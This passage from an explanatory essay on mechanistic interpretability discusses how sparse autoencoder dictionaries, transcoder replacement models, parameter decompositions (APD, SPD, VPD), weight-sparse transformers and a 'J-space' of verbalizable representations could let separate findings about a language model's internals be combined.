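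The instability depends partly on the method. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training made them overlap more. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the active features gave more consistent results than those that keep only the *k* strongest. Earlier studies that trained small dictionaries with this penalty on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many solutions that no small adjustment can improve.

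One team might explain a behaviour using five features from its dictionary. If each feature independently has a 42% chance of having a counterpart in another team's dictionary, the probability that all five do is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%. With so little overlap, the teams need a translation between their features before they can combine their findings. The low overlap doesn't show that either team is wrong about the activations, because the second dictionary may hold the same information, divided differently.

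### Features that split and recombine

Dictionary size also changes the units an autoencoder finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B.

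To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues took a feature from a larger dictionary, added it to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction again. Suppose an activation has a strength of 1 along a direction for chemistry. If the smaller dictionary has no chemistry feature, its reconstruction misses this part, and adding the feature removes the error. If it already has one, the total becomes 2 and the reconstruction is wrong by 1. They found many features that reduced the error, so the smaller dictionaries had left information out. Features that increased the error could replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary, often in groups. By adding new features and swapping overlapping ones, they moved in stages from 768 features to 12,288, and both steps improved the reconstruction on average.

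The experiment also shows that pooling two dictionaries does not give a joint model, because the pooled dictionary would count shared content twice. Researchers would first have to find which groups of features correspond, as Leask and colleagues did for their swaps. Those correspondences could serve as bridge laws for what each feature reads, but the team chose them by how similar the features' directions were and did not test whether interventions on corresponding groups have the same effects.

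A larger dictionary often divides a broad feature into narrower ones. An earlier study found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. But some features in larger dictionaries resembled several features in smaller ones, which suggested that the larger dictionaries had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one for a blue square. Training rewards dictionaries that use few features at once, so it can favour the nine combinations even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

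To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts it found tended to resemble features from smaller dictionaries. This shows that the Einstein direction can be written as a sum, but not that the network uses the parts separately. Researchers could check this by changing only the "Germany" part and asking the model about both Einstein's country and his profession, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested whether a city's attributes could change independently.

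Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This advice is sensible for a single study, but two studies that follow it may end up with different units.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Paulo and Belrose point out that people who hope to list every feature in a model seem to assume it has a unique, objective decomposition that autoencoders can uncover. They cite Lewis Smith, who has questioned this kind of assumption, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis. The results on dictionaries are the most direct evidence against the claim that autoencoders uncover the decomposition, because a network could still have a unique set of features that current training methods miss.

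A complete list of features might also leave out how the features are arranged. Leask and colleagues cite work on GPT-2 in which the features for the days of the week form a circle. Seven separate entries for Monday to Sunday would not record that Monday is next to Tuesday, which a network needs to work out what day it will be in two days. To include the order, a model would need either one variable for the whole circle or a description of how the seven features are arranged.

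Most findings in the earlier cases do not depend on the strong hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT uses a direction for "mine" without claiming that everything in the network is a direction. The hypothesis matters when researchers build a model of the whole network from a dictionary, because the model then omits any computation that doesn't fit the dictionary.

### Running a replacement for part of the network

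A dictionary for one layer describes what the layer holds, but not how the network computes it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) therefore built a replacement model that runs on features. A transformer's attention moves information between tokens, and its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, one feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers.

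The replacement only approximates the original. Suppose the real MLPs add 5 to a number in the activation and the active features add 4.2. The missing 0.8 goes into an error term. Adding it back makes this step exact for that prompt, but the dictionary doesn't explain where the 0.8 came from. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for the method, shows such errors as separate nodes. It calculates how strongly each active feature, error node and input token affects the other features and the output. The graph therefore shows what the error nodes affect but not what produces them. If their effects are large, a graph can match the network perfectly on its prompt and still leave much of the computation unexplained.

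The resulting attribution graph applies to one prompt because the researchers freeze the attention pattern and scaling factors that the network calculated for that prompt, according to *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on "Circuit Tracing". With these fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product. For example, suppose a feature at the word "Alice" has strength 2, a later token gives "Alice" an attention weight of 0.9, and the connecting weight is 1. The feature contributes 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. In another prompt, the attention weight might be 0.1 and the contribution 0.2. Each graph is right for its own prompt, but neither explains why the attention changed. Averaging the two contributions gives 1.0, which is wrong for both prompts.

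Two such graphs are therefore two findings, each tested over a narrow range. They share a dictionary, so the same feature can appear in both, which is an advantage over graphs from different training runs. To join them, researchers would also have to explain how the network sets its attention. Even then, the joined graph would describe a replacement model whose parts differ from the network's own. It is closer to an embedding than to a literal reduction, because a transcoder feature represents something the MLPs do but is not part of them.

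### Splitting the weights themselves

The second route looks for mechanisms in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that this is natural if training writes mechanisms directly into the weights. Researchers can write all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed expressing this list as a sum of several lists, each as long as the original, called parameter components.

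Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and layers, but together they would form one component. The network needs that component when a prompt is about the sky, but researchers should be able to remove it for a prompt about trains without changing the output.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components to meet three aims:

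1. **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights.
2. **Minimality:** on each input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. **Simplicity:** each component uses few directions and few layers.

For the second aim, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the *k* components with the largest effects, and trains their sum to reproduce what the network does. Braun and colleagues tested it on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. But every component is as large as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on *k*, whose right value nobody knows in advance for a real model.

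*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed both features of the method. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads the activation along one direction and writes along another. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one subcomponent needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. Subcomponents that work together can later be grouped into a larger component.

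The new method also has no fixed *k*. For each input, a small trained function gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent is unchanged, and if g is 0, the method may remove it wholly, partly or not at all. Training pushes the importances towards 0 while requiring the output to stay the same under these random reductions. A subcomponent should therefore keep a high importance only for inputs on which the network needs it.

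Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on toy networks too:

| Toy network | What the method found |
|---|---|
| Squeezes 5 features into 2 numbers and recovers them | 5 subcomponents, one per feature, although 20 were available |
| The same, with a middle layer that copies the 2 numbers | The same 5, plus 2 that together do the copying |
| Computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons | 100 subcomponents in the input weights, one per function, and 50 in the output weights that always act together |

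These are good results for networks with known answers, but they were sensitive to the random starting point in versions spread over several layers. This approach can therefore have the same main weakness as learned dictionaries.

### One sum and many ways to divide it

The weights route seems closer to Friedman's literal reduction, because the components are made of the network's own weights. If they add up exactly, there is no reconstruction error and no second network to compare with the first. But the sum alone does not determine the components. The copying layer in the second toy network shows this in miniature. It multiplies two numbers by the identity matrix, which one can split in many ways, including these:

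| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Split along the original axes | [1 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 0 1] |
| Split along the diagonals | [½ ½; ½ ½] | [½ −½; −½ ½] |

A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. Both splits express the identity matrix as a sum of two rank-one parts. In the first split, one part copies the first number and the other copies the second. In the second split, one part copies the average of the two numbers into both places, and the other adds each number's difference from that average. If two researchers each label a part from a different split, both labels describe a real part of the weights, but neither identifies a separate mechanism. If researchers group the two subcomponents of either split into one component, they get the joint description that the layer copies both numbers.

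The same issue led to a disagreement about the third toy network. Braun and colleagues had divided its output weights into about 100 components, roughly one per function. The later method found a single component made of 50 subcomponents, which writes the neurons' results back into the activation for every function. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier split was a mistake caused by a poor choice of *k*. The new components match the network's own computations more closely, which gives this view some support. Both sets of components were meant to add up to the same weights, so Bushnaq and colleagues needed other evidence to choose between them.

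Components can add up exactly to a network's weights and still be meaningless. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a decomposition with one component for each training input. The researcher chooses each component so that it gives the right output on its own input, and marks it as unimportant on all others. She then adds a component equal to the network's weights minus all the others, and never uses it. The components sum to the network's weights and reproduce every training output, but they amount to a lookup table, much like the unrestricted alignments that Sutter and colleagues studied.

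### Decomposing a language model

The 2026 paper rules out such lookup tables with a stricter test. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses random reductions of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, but also searches for the reductions that damage the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand them. The made-up components would fail this test because switching on a few that belong to other inputs would disrupt the answer.

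Earlier work had applied the random version to a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices, all but the ones that convert tokens to activations and activations to predictions. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 had any effect, and the model used an average of about 205 of them at each token.

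They then ran the model with different versions of its weights. The table shows its prediction error (loss), and the share of the original training after which the model would have had the same loss:

| Weights | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
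| Each one multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The subcomponents do not sum exactly to the original weights, so the second row falls short of the first. The researchers make the sum exact by adding a remainder, much as an error term completes a replacement model. The remainder is small and should never be necessary. The last row shows a larger gap, because keeping only the important subcomponents on each input gives a noticeably worse model than the original. The GPT-4 autoencoder mentioned earlier had a similar equivalent of 10% after replacing just one layer, but GPT-4 is a far larger model, so the comparison is rough.

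Reducing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents together can also greatly change the decomposed model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful reductions and measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is 0 when predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320.

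Weight decomposition clearly did better than the dictionaries at avoiding endless splitting. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of features in use in transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that subcomponents don't keep splitting as more are made available. It is weaker evidence that the decomposition is unique, since two runs can use the same number of parts without using the same parts.

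### When explanations of two inputs can be added

VPD's stricter test also gives a formal condition for combining explanations. Let S₁ be the set of subcomponents that explains the output on input x₁, and S₂ the set that explains it on x₂. Write f(x | S) for the output on x when only the subcomponents in S are present. If every other subcomponent is truly unimportant on each input, then

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂ together)

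f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂ together)

One set of weights then works for both inputs, with no rule for switching between sets. Ordinary explanations need not meet this condition. Suppose that on x₁ subcomponent A contributes 5 to the output, B adds 2 and C subtracts 2. The network's output is 5, and A alone also gives 5, so {A} looks like a complete explanation. But if the explanation of x₂ is {B}, joining the two gives 7 on x₁ instead of 5. Under the strict test, B and C both count as important on x₁ even though their effects cancel, because removing either one alone changes the output.

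The test can make explanations much longer. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. A graph of 14 subcomponents predicts the bracket when all the others are absent, but fails when harmful combinations of them are present. The model also predicts a bracket for the shorter text "< u", and there the researchers selected a graph with the harmful combinations present, which had 162 subcomponents. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the prompts differ, but they suggest how much a short explanation can leave out if nobody has to combine it with others.

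Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much resistance is enough. Requiring too much is also a problem, because an adversarial search can add up tiny effects from parts that play almost no role, much like the compounding errors that weakened the proofs of Gross and colleagues. They suggest requiring resistance only to combinations that researchers are likely to use. For joining explanations, these are the combinations formed from the explanations of other inputs. Researchers could test them directly by pairing many prompts, running each pair with both sets of subcomponents, and recording how often both outputs stay the same. Bushnaq and colleagues propose directing the adversarial search at such combinations.

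### What the parts do

Adding subcomponents' weights is also simpler than adding their effects. Suppose a neuron applies ReLU to its input, and two subcomponents supply 3 and −2. Together they give ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but adding their separate outputs would give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. Predicting the neuron's output therefore requires knowing how the subcomponents interact inside it, as well as what each contributes. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on such interactions. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a prompt, but don't contain enough information to calculate the output. Decomposing weights has therefore not yet produced a complete high-level model either.

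VPD has, however, located some mechanisms that a search through the network's standard parts would miss. Each attention layer in this model has six heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. In the second attention layer, VPD found two subcomponents, each spread over several heads, that together make tokens attend to the ones just before them. Removing one of them sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. Researchers studying different heads could each have found part of this mechanism, and the subcomponents describe those parts together.

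Other subcomponents are harder to label. Some seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation was positive or negative along the direction they read. A rank-one subcomponent can combine two mechanisms even though it is simple as a matrix. The training objective penalizes subcomponents that the network uses often, which is meant to separate such cases, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

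Interventions can provide evidence for a subcomponent's label that the sum of the subcomponents cannot. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that was active mainly on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it writes so that the model would predict the letter "o", turning the emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked but also had some effect on other text. A small weight change trained on 947 examples was better at producing the "o" and affected other text less, but one trained on 10 examples affected distant text more than the manual edit did. The researchers chose this case because it looked easy, so it shows that a label can guide an edit but not that most labels can.

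Subcomponents thus satisfy one half of a literal reduction, because they are parts of the network, up to a small remainder, and a finding about one of them has a definite location. Calling one "the emoticon subcomponent" is an empirical claim that has been tested on a particular range of inputs. If it also does something else on text in another language, the label has to change, though the finding still refers to the same part of the network.

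### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can train a network to have simpler parts from the start, instead of looking for them in a finished network. Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of their models' weights to be zero. They then removed everything a model did not need for a given simple task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller on average than those from ordinary models with similar prediction error. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the rest of the model could not adequately replace it.

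Even single weights can be interpretable in weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested a sparse model trained on computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, for comparison. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually. This was not true of the dense models, where one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

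This makes findings easier to combine within a sparse network. Two researchers who study different tasks can list the connections each circuit uses and see where the lists overlap. They don't have to match dictionaries or choose how to divide a matrix. Finding a small circuit doesn't rule out alternative explanations, as the XOR networks showed, but if performance collapses when the circuit is removed, there is no spare copy elsewhere in the network.

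A circuit found in a sparse model does not by itself explain the ordinary models that people use. Gao and colleagues link the two with bridges, which are linear maps that convert the activations of an existing ordinary model into those of a sparse one and back. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation that starts in one model and passes through a bridge to finish in the other still predicts text well. For instance, the first three layers might come from the ordinary model and the rest from the sparse one.

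A bridge maps between two networks, so it supports an embedding and not an identity. It resembles the bridge laws discussed earlier, because evidence about the sparse model can support a claim about the ordinary one only to the extent that the bridge is accurate. Good average predictions along mixed paths show that the bridge preserves most of the information that later layers need. They don't show that both models compute the same steps between one bridge and the next, or that the bridge works for a rare behaviour that hardly affects the average. A more specific test would change one variable in the sparse circuit, carry the change across the bridge and check whether the ordinary model responds as the circuit predicts.

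### A space of concepts the model could put into words

Findings could also be combined through a part of the network that many tasks use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude, Anthropic's language model, has such a part. They compare it to the brain's global workspace, as described in a theory that a small share of brain activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically.

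They found this part with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's causal effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". For example, if a small push along one direction raises the score of "France" by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 in three contexts, the average effect is 0.4, and the lens would associate that direction with France. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

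The J-space could help combine findings because it gives them a common vocabulary. Two teams who use the same lens on the same model get their labels from the same procedure, whereas two separately trained dictionaries may not contain the same features. The researchers also report that the model can use one representation for several purposes. When "France" is active in the J-space, for example, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. A joint model of those three tasks could therefore have one variable for the country and three steps that use it.

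But the J-space covers only part of what a network does. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes it as lying within a band of intermediate layers. When researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still wrote fluently and interacted normally, but lost its more complex abilities. Grammar and simple factual recall mostly bypass the J-space, so findings about subject-verb agreement, for instance, would need to be combined elsewhere.

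Averaging over contexts may also remove details that a joint model needs. It did so for the single-property probes, which could detect "France" but not who lived there. Researchers who use the lens might likewise need a separate account of how the network connects countries to people.

Two findings with the same label may also describe different parts of the network. Two directions that both make the model more likely to say "France" would get the same name, just as the units u and w both carried the same sum. If only one of them affected the model's choice of currency, researchers could not combine findings about the two under that name. They could check by replacing the "France" representation with one for Japan and asking the model about the capital, currency and continent. If a single replacement, at the same place each time, changed all three answers to the ones for Japan, the three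 findings would share a variable.
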